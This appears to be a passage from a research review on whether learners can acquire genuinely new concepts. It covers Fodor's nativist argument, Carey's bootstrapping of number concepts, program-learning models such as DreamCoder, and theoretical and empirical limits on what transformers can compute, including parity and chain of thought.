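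Turing explains how a machine can behave differently after learning while its permanent rules stay the same. This doesn't refute Fodor's 1975 conclusion, because the permanent rules still determine which temporary rules the machine could ever have.

### Learning without testing a hypothesis

The 2008 version is the easiest to answer. *Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence, 2011) describes a dancer who misses a class on a Scottish country dance called Maxwell's Rant, a sequence of eight moves. She watches her classmates, builds up a description of the sequence and corrects her mistakes. On her last viewing she realises that only one move is missing, a "casting up" before the final turn. She has all the evidence she needs before she first puts the eight-part description together, so she tested hypotheses along the way without needing the finished concept.

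A less confident dancer might form the complete description and then watch again to check it, so she would have the concept before she finished confirming it. Margolis and Laurence reply that learning takes time and can include both forming the concept and checking it. That seems right, and neither dancer had the concept before she started watching.

People also form combinations without testing anything. Someone who sees a black swan for the first time acquires the concept *black swan*, and a logic student can get *valid argument* from a one-sentence definition. In both cases the new concept reflects what the person saw or heard, unlike one caused by a blow to the head. These examples establish the second grade of novelty but nothing beyond it, because the dancer already had a concept for each of the eight moves.

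Showing that some learning isn't hypothesis testing doesn't defeat the 1981 version either, because Laurence and Margolis restate it without mentioning hypotheses. In their restatement, concepts are either constructed from primitives or innate, and word-sized concepts aren't constructed from primitives, so they are innate. Answering this argument requires explaining how a learner could acquire a new primitive.

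### How a learner might acquire a new primitive

Laurence and Margolis offer an explanation based on Fodor's own theory of meaning. On that theory, a mental symbol means *dog* because dogs cause people to use it, and anything else that causes them to use it does so only because dogs do. A cat glimpsed on a dark road may make a driver think "dog", but it wouldn't if dogs didn't have that effect. The theory doesn't require the driver to know a definition or any particular fact about dogs. To acquire the concept, a learner therefore needs a new symbol and what Laurence and Margolis call a sustaining mechanism, which reliably connects the symbol with dogs.

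They suggest how a child might build one. She sees an unfamiliar animal, perhaps while hearing a new noun, and creates a mental symbol for it. She stores the animal's shape, and later its movements, sounds and markings. She also assumes that animals of this kind share some hidden property that makes them what they are, so she will stop applying the symbol to a lifelike toy once she discovers it is a toy. Experiments suggest that children do tend to rely on shape and to assume that hidden properties matter. When Barbara Landau and her colleagues taught three-year-olds a new noun for a rigid object, the children accepted it for objects of the same shape 95% of the time and for objects of other shapes 60% of the time. Gelman and Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds to imagine removing the insides or the outsides of things such as dogs. The children more often said that losing the insides would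 change what the thing was or what it could do.

The information the child stores keeps the symbol linked to dogs, but it isn't what the symbol means, so she could replace all of it and still have the same concept. No combination of her earlier concepts is equivalent to the new one, so this would be a gain of the fourth grade. This conclusion depends on Fodor's theory of meaning, and Laurence and Margolis say that nobody knows which theory of meaning is correct. Their account also needs a good deal of innate structure, including a bias towards shape and a belief in hidden properties. But these can help a child learn thousands of concepts, so it is far more plausible that they are innate than that *carburetor* is.

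Weiskopf proposes a mechanism he calls coining. A child hears a teacher call several quite different-looking objects "fragile". She judges that the teacher is talking about some property, and creates a new symbol for it, whatever it is. At first she can pick out the property only as "the property teacher is calling 'fragile'". The new symbol doesn't mean the same as that description, because glass would be fragile even if the teacher had never called anything fragile. So the child can now think directly about a property that she could previously think about only through a description.

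Coining explains how a symbol can come to refer to something new, but it gives the child little else. She can't yet tell which unfamiliar objects are fragile or predict what will happen if she drops one. A concept in this report's sense must let her do both, so she needs further learning before the coined symbol becomes a concept.

Both mechanisms use representations that the child already has, such as those of shapes, teachers and words. Shea argues in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that networks can learn without such representations. NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg described in 1987, learned to turn English text into a phonetic transcription. Before training, the units between its input and output carried information about the text only in the sense that their activations correlated with its features, and these activations formed no useful groups.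 After training, the activations fell into two clusters, one for vowels and one for consonants, and later units used the difference to choose sounds.

The training program produced these clusters by adjusting the network's weights to reduce errors in pronunciation. The network never represented a hypothesis about vowels and compared it with the evidence. Shea concludes that we can explain how a representation develops, and why it suits the learner's environment, without treating the change as an inference from earlier representations. Fodor had assumed that any change that wasn't such an inference was the same kind of change as one caused by a pill or surgery. By 2008 he accepted that people can acquire concepts without testing hypotheses, but said that innate constraints determine how they do it.

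Shea finds the same pattern in a theory of how babies learn faces. Half an hour after birth, babies prefer to look at moving patterns arranged like a face. This unlearned preference directs their attention to real faces, and a second system then learns to tell individuals apart. A baby who comes to recognise John has got the necessary information from seeing him. If the experience had merely triggered an innate concept, it would be a coincidence that the trigger was seeing John.

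Shea's account of training is convincing. A weight setting that the network has never had is a hypothesis only in a researcher's description of the network, so step 1 of Fodor's argument is false of learners like NETtalk. NETtalk is less convincing as an example of learning a concept, because Shea doesn't consistently distinguish concepts from representations in general, and because the vowel cluster served a single task, so we can't tell whether the network could have reused it. If the cluster does count as a concept, it is a new primitive and a gain of the fourth grade, even though the weight settings that produce it were always possible.

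### A mind with no expressive power left to gain

Rule and Piantadosi think the search for ways to extend the mind's expressive power starts from a mistake. Even a very simple system can be Turing-universal, meaning that it can carry out every possible computation given enough time and memory. One example is Rule 110, a row of black and white squares with eight instructions for updating each square based on its colour and those of its two neighbours. Extra instructions could make a universal system faster, but could not enable it to compute anything new.

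In their view, human minds are also universal. Turing modelled his original machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and people can learn universal systems such as programming languages and reason about how they behave. If the mind is a computation, so is every concept, and a universal mind could in principle express all of them from the start. Whether a given neural network is universal is a separate question.

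People's skill with programming languages doesn't establish Rule and Piantadosi's claim that there is no theoretical limit on the computations a mind can build, run and analyse. Someone with unlimited paper can follow the rules of any universal system, but that is an ability of the person and the paper together. Rule and Piantadosi say they mean more than following rules, but the evidence for that is weaker than they suggest.

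Even if they are right about universality, Rule and Piantadosi agree with Fodor's 1975 conclusion that learning can't raise the expressive power of the whole system. They reject his assumption that acquiring a concept would have to raise it. The expressive power of a learner's machinery is different from that of the concepts it has built so far. If a calculator program that handles only whole numbers is updated to handle fractions, the program can now represent one-half, but the laptop's processor gains no new abilities. The same could be true of Carey's child who first understands fractions. The fourth grade of novelty compares a new concept with the learner's earlier concepts, so a learner could achieve it without any change in its machinery.

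For this to work, the learner must be able to build concepts out of something other than concepts. Rule and Piantadosi point out that a text file is made of bits, not smaller text files. Similarly, *dachshund* might consist of many simpler computations even if it has no definition in terms of other concepts. They add that concepts must have some internal structure, because otherwise the mind couldn't tell *dog* from *cat*.

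This last point is weaker than it looks. The letters in "dog" and "cat" distinguish the words but don't describe the animals. Fodor could accept that mental symbols have this kind of internal structure and deny that it contributes to their meaning. The comparison with files is more damaging to the 1981 version, which treats every concept as either a combination of other concepts or innate. It shows that another possibility exists, though not that human minds use it.

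### Combining at most five symbols

Real minds and machines have limited memory. Rule and Piantadosi show why this matters with the example of a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once. It has six primitives, A to F, and the order of the symbols matters. The mind can't express the concept ABCDEF, which has six parts, but it can express ABC and DEF. If it names these X and Y, it can then express the six-part concept as XY.

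Psychologists call this chunking. Of the 6⁶ = 46,656 six-part concepts that can be written as strings of six primitives, only the 1,724 that contain ABC or DEF now fit within the limit. FEDCBA, for example, still doesn't fit. A learner therefore has to choose its chunks well. Experience can guide the choice, as in DreamCoder, a program that names useful pieces of code it has already written.

Fodor had an answer to such arguments. He granted in 1975 that a mind with more memory might express new concepts, but he doubted that learning would cause the increase in memory, and he considered practical limits theoretically uninteresting. His argument was about a mind with unlimited resources, which could always have written out ABCDEF in full, so X and Y would only be abbreviations.

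Chunking answers Fodor's doubt about learning, since the mind in the example expresses something new with no more memory than before. Limits matter a great deal to someone who asks what a particular child or machine can think, because every actual learner has them, though they don't matter to someone who asks what a system of symbols could express in principle. Rule and Piantadosi add that unlimited resources wouldn't help Fodor if the mind is universal, since a universal mind has no expressive power left to gain. Chunking certainly establishes the third grade of novelty, but it establishes the fourth only if we count just the combinations the learner could actually have formed.

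### Possessing a concept by degrees

Rule and Piantadosi also deny that a learner must either have a concept or lack it. They propose to measure possession in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes/no question:

degree of possession of *c* = T(*c*) − R(*c*)

Let T(*c*) be the total information needed to specify the concept *c*. The learner still has to extract part of this information, R(*c*), from its environment before it can represent *c*, and it must already have the rest, T(*c*) − R(*c*).

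In the oatmeal example from the start of this report, eight yes/no answers, one for each bowl, identify one of 256 possible categories, so T is 8 bits. A learner with no bias has to get all eight answers by tasting, so R is also 8 bits and its degree of possession is 8 − 8 = 0. After tasting five bowls, it needs only three more answers, so its degree of possession of the true category rises to 8 − 3 = 5 bits.

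The learner restricted to conjunctions chooses among 27 categories, which takes log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits. It therefore possesses "hot and not reeking" to a degree of about 3.25 bits before tasting anything. It can never learn "hot or reeking, but not both", however much it tastes, so R for that category is infinite. Rule and Piantadosi call such a concept anti-possessed. They think people may mildly anti-possess relativity, because ordinary ideas of space and time make it harder to learn than its total information would suggest.

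Rule and Piantadosi use the example of the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate at 587,000 bits. A word processor with an ordinary keyboard possesses almost none of it, because the typist has to supply nearly everything. If the program instead has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, the user has to supply only their order. Choosing one of the 19! possible orders (about 1.2 × 10¹⁷) takes 57 bits. With a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences, Rule and Piantadosi calculate that the user has to supply 36,316 bits, so the program possesses 94% of the text. They seem to have used natural logarithms for this calculation. In bits, the figure is about 52,393, which makes the program's share 91%.

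The measure shows how much easier some concepts are than others for a given learner to reach, which a yes-or-no answer leaves out. A researcher could estimate R for a network from the number of examples it needs and the information in each. But the measure removes Fodor's distinction between learning a concept and fixing a belief. When the unbiased learner tasted five bowls, its degree of possession rose by 5 bits both for the true category and for each of the seven wrong ones that fit the results. The learner had only eliminated hypotheses, which is the first grade of novelty. Rule and Piantadosi accept this consequence and conclude that belief fixation is itself a form of concept learning. Fodor could reply that they have changed what "concept learning" means.

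### Having a concept and being able to acquire it

The philosopher Georges Rey defended Fodor in 2014 by distinguishing two kinds of expressive power. Semantic expressive power covers everything a system could represent, while functioning psychological expressive power covers what it can actually use in its thinking. Rey thought Carey's account of how children acquire the concept of number might explain a gain in functioning power. But he held that the children could already express number concepts in principle, so their semantic power had not increased. The same reply works against chunking, if we ignore limits on memory. On Rey's view, learning can produce the third grade of novelty, but nothing in these accounts produces the fourth.

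Carey answered that if the potential to develop a concept counts as possessing it, then possession is "unproblematic, but empty" (quoted by Rule and Piantadosi). Nobody denies that people had the potential to develop the concepts they later developed, so by this standard even the strongest opponent of innate ideas has to agree that people possess all their concepts at birth. Rule and Piantadosi make the same point about someone who has six avocados and picks four more. Having had the potential to get ten doesn't mean that this person had ten all along.

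Carey is right about the word "possess", but Rey's distinction is still useful for machines. Two networks with the same architecture have the same semantic expressive power, even if one has random weights and the other has had months of training. Expressive power is therefore almost no guide to what either network can do now, but it does limit what they can learn, because no amount of training will make a network compute a function that no setting of its weights computes.

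## How can a learner build a concept it could not use before?

Children learn to recite "one, two, three, four, five" soon after they turn two, and they can touch a row of toys one by one as they say the words. They take about another year and a half to work out how counting tells them the number of toys. The counting numbers are the best-studied case of people gaining concepts they apparently couldn't use before.

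### From "one" to the whole list

Carey (2004), in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, describes the usual test. An experimenter puts a pile of pennies in front of a child and asks for a certain number of them. At first, the child hands over one penny when asked for one, but grabs a handful when asked for two, three or five, and the handful for "five" is no bigger than the handful for "two". Researchers call her a one-knower. After six to nine months she becomes a two-knower, who gives one or two correctly and a handful for anything else, and some months later a three-knower. Some children also go through a four-knower stage. Then, at about three and a half, the child works out how counting gives the meaning of all the number words on her list at once.

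Children who have made this jump also correct their mistakes differently. Suppose the experimenter asks for four pennies, gets the wrong number, and asks the child to count them and fix it. Children who understand counting always change the pile in the right direction. One-, two- and three-knowers almost always add pennies, even after just counting six. They can carry out the counting routine but don't connect it with how many pennies there are.

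Infants already have two systems that carry information about number, but Carey argues that neither can represent a number like fifteen. One system represents the approximate number of items in a set. Seven-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 and 16 from 32, but not 8 from 12, so their success depends on the ratio between the two numbers. This system can barely distinguish 24 from 25, although they differ by one, just as 2 and 3 do.

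The other system tracks objects with a separate mental symbol for each, so it is exact but handles very few. When infants of 10 to 14 months see three objects go into a box, they reach in until they have taken out all three. If they see four go in, they stop searching even when they have taken out only one.

### Carey's bootstrapping account

Carey thinks that children build the number concepts from these resources and the words they have memorised. She calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It has four steps:

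1. The child memorises the count list as a meaningless sequence, like "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". She knows which word comes next and nothing else about most of the words. Carey calls such words placeholders.
2. She learns "one", "two" and "three" separately, using the system that tracks small sets. For example, "two" applies to any set that she can match one-to-one with a pair of mental symbols.
3. She notices an analogy between two kinds of order. Moving from "one" to "two" on the list goes with adding one object to a set, and so does moving from "two" to "three".
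4. She generalises. If a word refers to sets of *n* objects, the next word refers to sets of *n* + 1. "Five" now means one more than four, even though she can't keep five separate objects in mind.

A placeholder starts with almost no content, like the symbol that the child in Weiskopf's example coins for "fragile". But a child learns the order of the number words before their meanings, and uses that order to give them meanings. Carey concludes that the child can now represent the positive integers, which nothing in her mind could represent before. That would be a gain of the fourth grade.

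Evidence from other languages supports the second step. Chinese and Japanese don't distinguish singular from plural nouns. Children who speak them learn the count list as early as English speakers but become one-knowers several months later. Russian grammar treats sets of two, three and four differently from sets of five to ten, and Russian one- and two-knowers hand over fewer objects when asked for "two", "three" or "four" than when asked for "five" or more. These results suggest that children first learn number words somewhat as they learn "a" and "some". However, the results don't test the analogy in the third step.

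The jump may also involve less understanding than the penny test suggests. In *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, Das, Cheyette and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others showing that many children who pass the test can't say whether six or nine is more, or whether adding one to seven gives eight or nine. A child who understood "eight" as "one more than seven" should find the last question easy. Some children probably first discover a procedure for producing the right number of pennies, and only later acquire number concepts they can use in other reasoning.

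### Does the analogy presuppose the numbers?

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, object that Carey's fourth step doesn't single out the counting numbers. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite the list up to "nine", know what "one", "two" and "three" mean, and draw the inference Carey describes. Fran then learns the rest of the ordinary list, while Jan learns a list that goes back to the beginning after "nine".

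| Cookies on the plate | Fran's answer | Jan's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | nine | nine |
| 10 | ten | none |
| 11 | eleven | one |
| 21 | twenty-one | one |

Jan follows the rule as faithfully as Fran, moving to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie. But she has only ten numbers, and they repeat like the hours on a clock. The rule leads to the counting numbers only if the child's list never ends or repeats. Rips and colleagues conclude that the inference presupposes the structure it is supposed to explain.

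One could reply that real parents teach the ordinary list. Rips and colleagues answer that the child must then learn how to continue the list from any point, and that bootstrapping doesn't explain how. They also say their objection is not just the general problem that any evidence fits many rules. When the twins draw the inference, neither has encountered a word after "nine", so they aren't choosing between two ways of continuing.

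Carey accepts part of this objection, since she says that a count list can represent the positive integers only if it includes a way of generating an infinite list. The analogy instead links a word's place on the list to the size of a set. Before making this inference, Fran can say "seven" but can't fetch seven cookies on request, and afterwards she can. The objection doesn't undermine this achievement, because she has already memorised which word comes next, up to "nine". But it does show that bootstrapping needs a further explanation of how children learn that numbers never run out.

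Georges Rey later complained that Carey hadn't dealt with the problem of choosing among generalisations that fit the same data. Carey replied with an account of how learners could gain new primitives. Like every theory of learning, hers needs some inductive bias to rule out strange generalisations.

### A program that learns to count

Some critics also called bootstrapping too vague. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, responded with a working computer model. Its input is a series of number words, each paired with a set of objects. For example, it might receive "two cats" together with two cats, a horse and three dogs. It has to find a short program that takes a set and returns the right word, using these building blocks:

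- tests for whether a set contains exactly one, two or three objects;
- operations that select an object from a set, remove objects, or combine sets;
- the logical operations "and", "or", "not" and "if";
- operations that move forwards or backwards on the count list and check whether two words are the same;
- recursion, which lets a program use itself as one of its own steps.

A two-knower's program returns "one" for one object, "two" for two, and nothing for larger sets. The program of a learner who understands counting returns "one" for a single object. For a larger set, it removes one object, finds the word for the remaining objects, and returns the next word on the list. Given four ducks, it removes one at a time until a single duck is left, starts from "one", and moves three places along the list to "four".

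The model chooses among programs with Bayes' rule:

P(program | data) ∝ P(program) × P(data | program)

The first factor on the right favours short programs that reuse the same parts, and adds a penalty for recursion. The second measures how well the program predicts the words. In the main simulation, with ten words on the list, a program gave a probability of 0.775 to a word it predicted correctly and 0.025 to any other word. A program with no answer gave each of the ten words a probability of 0.1. A program therefore scores better on this factor with no answer than with a wrong one, which is why the model, like a real two-knower, doesn't give "five" a specific wrong meaning.

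The sudden jump also follows from these numbers, even though the evidence built up steadily. The recursion penalty made the counting program about 72 billion times less likely at the start. Each time the model received "four" or a larger word with the right set, the counting program became 7.75 times more likely (0.775 / 0.1) relative to a three-knower's program. If we ignore the difference in length between the two programs and the occasional wrong word, the counting program was still about 90 times less likely after ten such examples, but about 39 times more likely after fourteen. Adults rarely use the larger number words with small children, so these examples accumulate slowly.

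Piantadosi and colleagues gave their model word frequencies from recordings of speech to children aged 20 to 40 months. The model learned "one", "two" and "three" in order and then jumped to the counting program. But the timing of the jump depended on the recursion penalty, which they set by hand. Without an extra penalty, the model jumped soon after the one-knower stage, and with a much larger penalty it went through a long four-knower stage. A wide range of penalties in between gave roughly the right pattern, so the model explains well why children make a jump, but explains its timing less well.

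When the researchers labelled sets of six "one", sets of seven "two", and so on, the model also learned a counting system that repeats after five. This shows that the researchers hadn't ruled out such systems in advance. With ordinary data the model didn't learn them, because they need longer programs and give wrong answers for larger sets.

This only partly answers Rips and colleagues, because Jan's list of number words loops back to its start, whereas the model's list is fixed. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a learner who has met 50 new number words in a row should expect a 51st. That is reasonable, but not every child draws this conclusion. Piantadosi and colleagues quote an interview with a child who insisted that the numbers end at "million and ninety-nine" and then start again from zero.

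The researchers didn't build in a function that turns each number into the next one, but they built in every part needed to make one, including recursion. The hypothesis space consisted of all the ways of combining these parts, so it contained the counting program from the start, and learning only changed the program's probability. Piantadosi and colleagues agree that the novelty comes from combination and that the underlying system stays the same. The model is therefore a clear case of the second grade of novelty, and it doesn't affect Fodor's 1975 conclusion about expressive power.

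It also differs from Carey's account because no analogy drives the change. A model given only the words "one", "two" and "three" would remain a three-knower, since the simpler program would fit all its data.

### Turning solutions into new building blocks

The number model had the same building blocks at the end of learning as at the beginning. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, adds to its own, an approach that researchers call library learning. It works through a collection of tasks in repeated rounds:

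1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks. At first it solves only the easiest ones.
2. It looks for fragments that its solutions share. If naming a fragment makes the solutions and the library shorter overall, it adds the fragment to the library as a routine.
3. It trains a neural network to guess which routines a new task will need. The network practises on tasks that DreamCoder has already solved and on others that it generates from the library.
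4. It searches again, and can now use each routine as a single step.

On tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder learned one routine that keeps only the items meeting some condition and another that finds the largest item. It then combined them into a third routine that finds the nth-smallest item. To find the second-smallest number in the list 9, 2, 7, this routine keeps the numbers with fewer than two others below them, which are 2 and 7, and takes the larger, 7. DreamCoder could sort the list into 2, 7, 9 by calling the third routine for each place in turn. The same program would be far longer if written in the original building blocks.

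Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, allowing ten minutes for each. It solved 4 before learning and 86 after training on a separate set of problems. Training improved both the library and the neural network, so the gain can't be attributed to the library alone.

Rule and Piantadosi point out that researchers in this field call any named routine a "primitive", even if it stands for a long combination. DreamCoder could have written out a learned routine in full from the start, so the routine isn't a primitive concept in Fodor's sense. It is a good example of the third grade and has the same practical advantage as chunking.

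Later systems have mainly made library learning faster and easier to follow. Stitch, by Matthew Bowers and colleagues (2023), finds useful fragments thousands of times faster than DreamCoder's method. LILO, by Gabriel Grand and colleagues (2024), combines Stitch with a language model that proposes programs and gives the routines readable names and descriptions. But the language model was trained on a lot of human code, so it is harder to tell whether such a system worked out a routine itself or already had it from its training data.

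### Models that add a new kind of thing

Das and colleagues argue that neither the 2012 model nor DreamCoder answers Fodor, because both start with everything they need to express what they later learn. Their own model can add a new type, meaning a kind of thing with its own values and operations. They use this to formalize Carey's analogy.

A three-knower understands only the number words "one", "two" and "three". Each step from one of these words to the next matches the addition of one object, and the learner can save memory by storing this relation instead of three unrelated meanings. But the system for tracking small sets handles at most four objects, so it can't extend the relation to "five". The learner therefore creates a type whose values are the number words, with its own operation for adding. It can then define "five" as one more than "four" without picturing five objects.

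This better explains the timing of the jump. A two-knower has seen only one case where the next number word goes with one more object, so it has no pattern to notice yet. Das and colleagues also cite an experiment in which extra practice at counting one to three objects made the jump happen earlier. In the 2012 model, such practice shouldn't help a three-knower, who can already predict those words, but in Das and colleagues' model it helps the learner notice the analogy.

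They are less convincing about Fodor. Their model of number learning chooses among 75 candidate systems, which include the stages that children go through, so it selects the new type from a list the researchers wrote in advance. They also assume that learners have a general ability to define new types, which they argue is hard to use until something in the environment, such as the count list, suggests how. That could explain why children need the list and take so long to understand it, but it doesn't answer Fodor's 1975 argument, which set practical limits aside.

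In *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, Aguilar and Aguirre (2025) apply types to physics. A type restricts what can count as an answer. "2 PM" may be the wrong answer to "What time is it?", but it is the right type of answer, and "a burrito" isn't. They write rules for drawing a new distinction, preserving a property and changing a concept, and use them to reconstruct how Einstein came to see time as relative. In their reconstruction, an assumption and a conclusion change places. They then reproduce this path with a program that searches for other programs. This makes the reasoning unusually explicit, but they identified the pattern by studying the same episode, so the result doesn't show that their rules could produce a concept nobody has yet.

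The 2012 model and DreamCoder both trade simplicity against fit. Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, uses the same trade-off to decide when a learner should add a new dimension to its concepts. Suppose a learner's experiences are the points (3, 4) and (1, 2), but it can represent only the first coordinate. It misses the 4 and the 2, so its total squared error is 16 + 4 = 20. Adding the second dimension would remove this error, so the learner should add it if the fixed penalty for another dimension is less than 20. It should reject a dimension unrelated to the errors, which would add the penalty without reducing the error.

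In this theory, imagined experiences count toward the total error, just as real ones do. If a single observation has a squared error of 4 and the penalty for adding a dimension is 10, the observation doesn't justify adding one. If the learner then imagines the same observation twice more, the total error rises to 12, which does justify it. That seems wrong, because going over one observation again provides no new evidence.

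The theory proposes how a learner ought to change its concepts and doesn't model data from people. It also assumes that the learner's experience already contains the coordinate its concepts leave out, because the learner couldn't calculate the error without it. The Florentine experimenters' records, for example, had no such coordinate for heat.

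## Which concepts does a network's architecture put out of reach?

Suppose a network receives a row of zeros and ones and has to answer whether the number of ones is odd. Computer scientists call this function parity. A network might fail at it for three different reasons:

- No setting of its weights computes the function.
- Some setting does, but training rarely finds it.
- Training finds a setting that works for rows like those in the training data, but not for longer ones.

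People who claim that a kind of network "can't learn" something often don't say which of these they mean. Parity is a useful test case because transformers can fail at it for any of the three reasons, depending on how many layers they have and how long the row is.

Having a concept requires more than computing a function, because the network must also be able to reuse the concept. But a network that can't compute whether a row is odd can't have a concept that sorts rows into odd and even, so limits on the functions a network can compute also limit the concepts it can have.

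### What a network can represent

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved what are now called universal approximation theorems. They showed that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. For any margin of error, if the network has enough units, some setting of its weights keeps its output within that margin over the whole range.

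The theorems don't guarantee that training will find those weights, and they don't cover inputs outside the range. For example, many networks use units that replace negative sums with zero and leave positive sums unchanged. If such a network takes a single number as input, the graph of its output consists of straight segments. The graph can match a sine wave from 0 to 100 as closely as anyone likes, but after its last bend it continues in a straight line.

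The number of units required can also be enormous. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, note that a large enough network can compute any yes/no function of a row of bits, but that the size of the naive construction grows exponentially with the length of the row. For parity, it would need one unit for every row with an odd number of 1s, which is 8 units for 4 bits and about 550 billion for 40.

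Parity has a much smaller solution. For four bits, one unit detects whether at least one bit is 1, and three more detect whether at least two, at least three and all four are. The network adds the outputs of the first and third units and subtracts those of the second and fourth, which gives 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The same design needs only 40 units for 40 bits, but a network built for 40 bits has no input for a 41st.

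A transformer can accept a longer input because it uses the same weights at every position. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) identifies a limit on which functions a single setting of those weights can compute at every length. Each layer processes all positions at once, and the number of layers doesn't depend on the input. A longer input therefore adds calculations that run in parallel, but not calculations that build on one another.

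They proved that a simple kind of circuit can do everything such a transformer can. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed threshold. The circuit may get wider as the input gets longer, but the longest path through it stays the same length. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

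The proof assumes that each of the transformer's internal numbers has limited precision, with bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. That is enough to identify any position in the input, but not to store the whole input. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything assumed unlimited precision.

If Merrill and Sabharwal are right about what the circuits can't do, a transformer that answers immediately can't always decide whether a given grammar generates a given sentence, or whether a set of logical conditions has a solution. These conclusions depend on conjectures that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. The conclusions also concern exact solutions for inputs of any length, so a real transformer may still solve every case short enough to try in practice.

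Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff, because parallelism also makes it practical to train very large models. They suggest that these limits might help learning by narrowing the hypothesis space, but admit that they have no evidence for this.

### Writing out intermediate steps

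Current language models often write a chain of thought before they answer. Each word piece becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers, so later calculations can build on earlier ones. To work out whether the row 1, 0, 1, 1 has an odd or even number of 1s, a model could write "odd, odd, even, odd", using only the previous answer and one new bit at each step.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer gains from different numbers of steps. The table gives the results for an input of length *n*, with rough step counts for an input of 1,000 word pieces.

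| Intermediate steps | If *n* = 1,000 | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most what the shallow circuits can |
| Proportional to log *n* | 10 | At most what a computer can with memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | 1,000 | Anything a finite-state machine can, and possibly more |
| Proportional to *n*² | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets |
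| Any fixed power of *n* | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads its input. If the usual conjectures hold, a transformer without intermediate steps can't imitate every such machine. A logarithmic number of steps may add very little, since Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where it would help. The gains in the lower rows assume a slightly idealised transformer, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large one for as many steps as those rows require would probably be impractical. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues found that intermediate steps also help transformers with fixed precision, which can then solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need more layers.

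*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained models depend on these steps. In one task, each input symbol stands for one of 60 ways to rearrange five objects, and the network has to give the combined effect of the sequence. If the usual conjectures hold, no shallow circuit does better on long sequences than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

Experiments with transformers matched the theory's predictions. Small transformers trained to write the running result solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased what a network had written and made it answer without it, its accuracy fell to chance. Transformers trained to answer directly solved short sequences but failed on longer ones, and those with more layers handled longer sequences before failing.

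He and colleagues also tried this on open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, using competition mathematics problems. Erasing the chain of thought lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its word pieces lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. When the researchers kept only the beginning of the chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

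The mathematics results are harder to interpret. Nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on these problems. The models had also learned to answer after writing a chain of thought, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar situation. The experiment shows that the models take their answers from the chain, but it doesn't show that a single pass could never have found them.

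### Functions that training rarely finds

Shallow circuits can compute parity if their gates can count, as described above. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can't compute parity for rows of every length, but that two layers are enough under some impractical assumptions. They also showed that four layers are enough with ordinary attention and without those assumptions. Current language models have far more than four layers, so their architecture allows a solution.

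Yet researchers have consistently found it hard to train transformers on parity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this with a measure called average sensitivity. The sensitivity of a row is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, and average sensitivity is the average of this number over all possible rows.

Four bits give 16 rows. Flipping any bit changes whether the number of ones is odd, so every row has a sensitivity of 4 and the average is 4. For the function "all four are ones", the row 1111 has a sensitivity of 4, each of the four rows with exactly one zero has a sensitivity of 1, and the other eleven have 0. The average is (4 + 4) / 16 = 0.5.

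The difference grows with the length of the row. For rows of 100 bits, the average sensitivity is 100 for parity, about 8 for "Are most of the bits ones?" and 1 for "Is the first bit a one?" The majority question has a low average because a single bit matters only when the split is nearly even. Kozachinskiy and colleagues used the same measure in their proof about single layers, which shows that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer can't grow much faster than the square root of the row's length. That is enough for the majority question but not for parity.

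Sensitive functions are hard for transformers because attention takes weighted averages. If attention averages 100 bits evenly, flipping one bit changes the result by only 1/100, but for parity that small change must reverse the answer. The network can amplify the change with layer normalisation, which divides the activations at each position by their spread. When the activations are almost equal, their spread is close to zero, so dividing by it turns tiny differences into large ones.

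This works only if the weights keep the activations almost equal in the right way. Hahn and Rofin proved that for parity on long enough rows, even a tiny random change to the weights usually ruins the answers. Weights that compute parity therefore lie in very narrow valleys of the loss. Training moves the weights in small steps, so it can easily miss such a valley, and any small error in the weights matters more on longer rows.

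Their experiments support this. They trained transformers on four functions with rows of 4 to 30 bits, using ten sets of random starting weights for each function and length. The valleys narrowed steadily as the rows got longer for parity, but hardly changed for the other three functions. In the successful runs on 25-bit rows, the loss dropped suddenly just as the weights entered a narrow valley. Training can therefore find parity, at least for short rows.

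Writing out the running answer avoids the problem, because each step depends on only two bits and so has low sensitivity. With this method, the valleys stayed wide even for rows of about 300 bits. Merrill and Sabharwal describe a different benefit. Their theory doesn't predict that parity needs intermediate steps, since a transformer can represent it without them.

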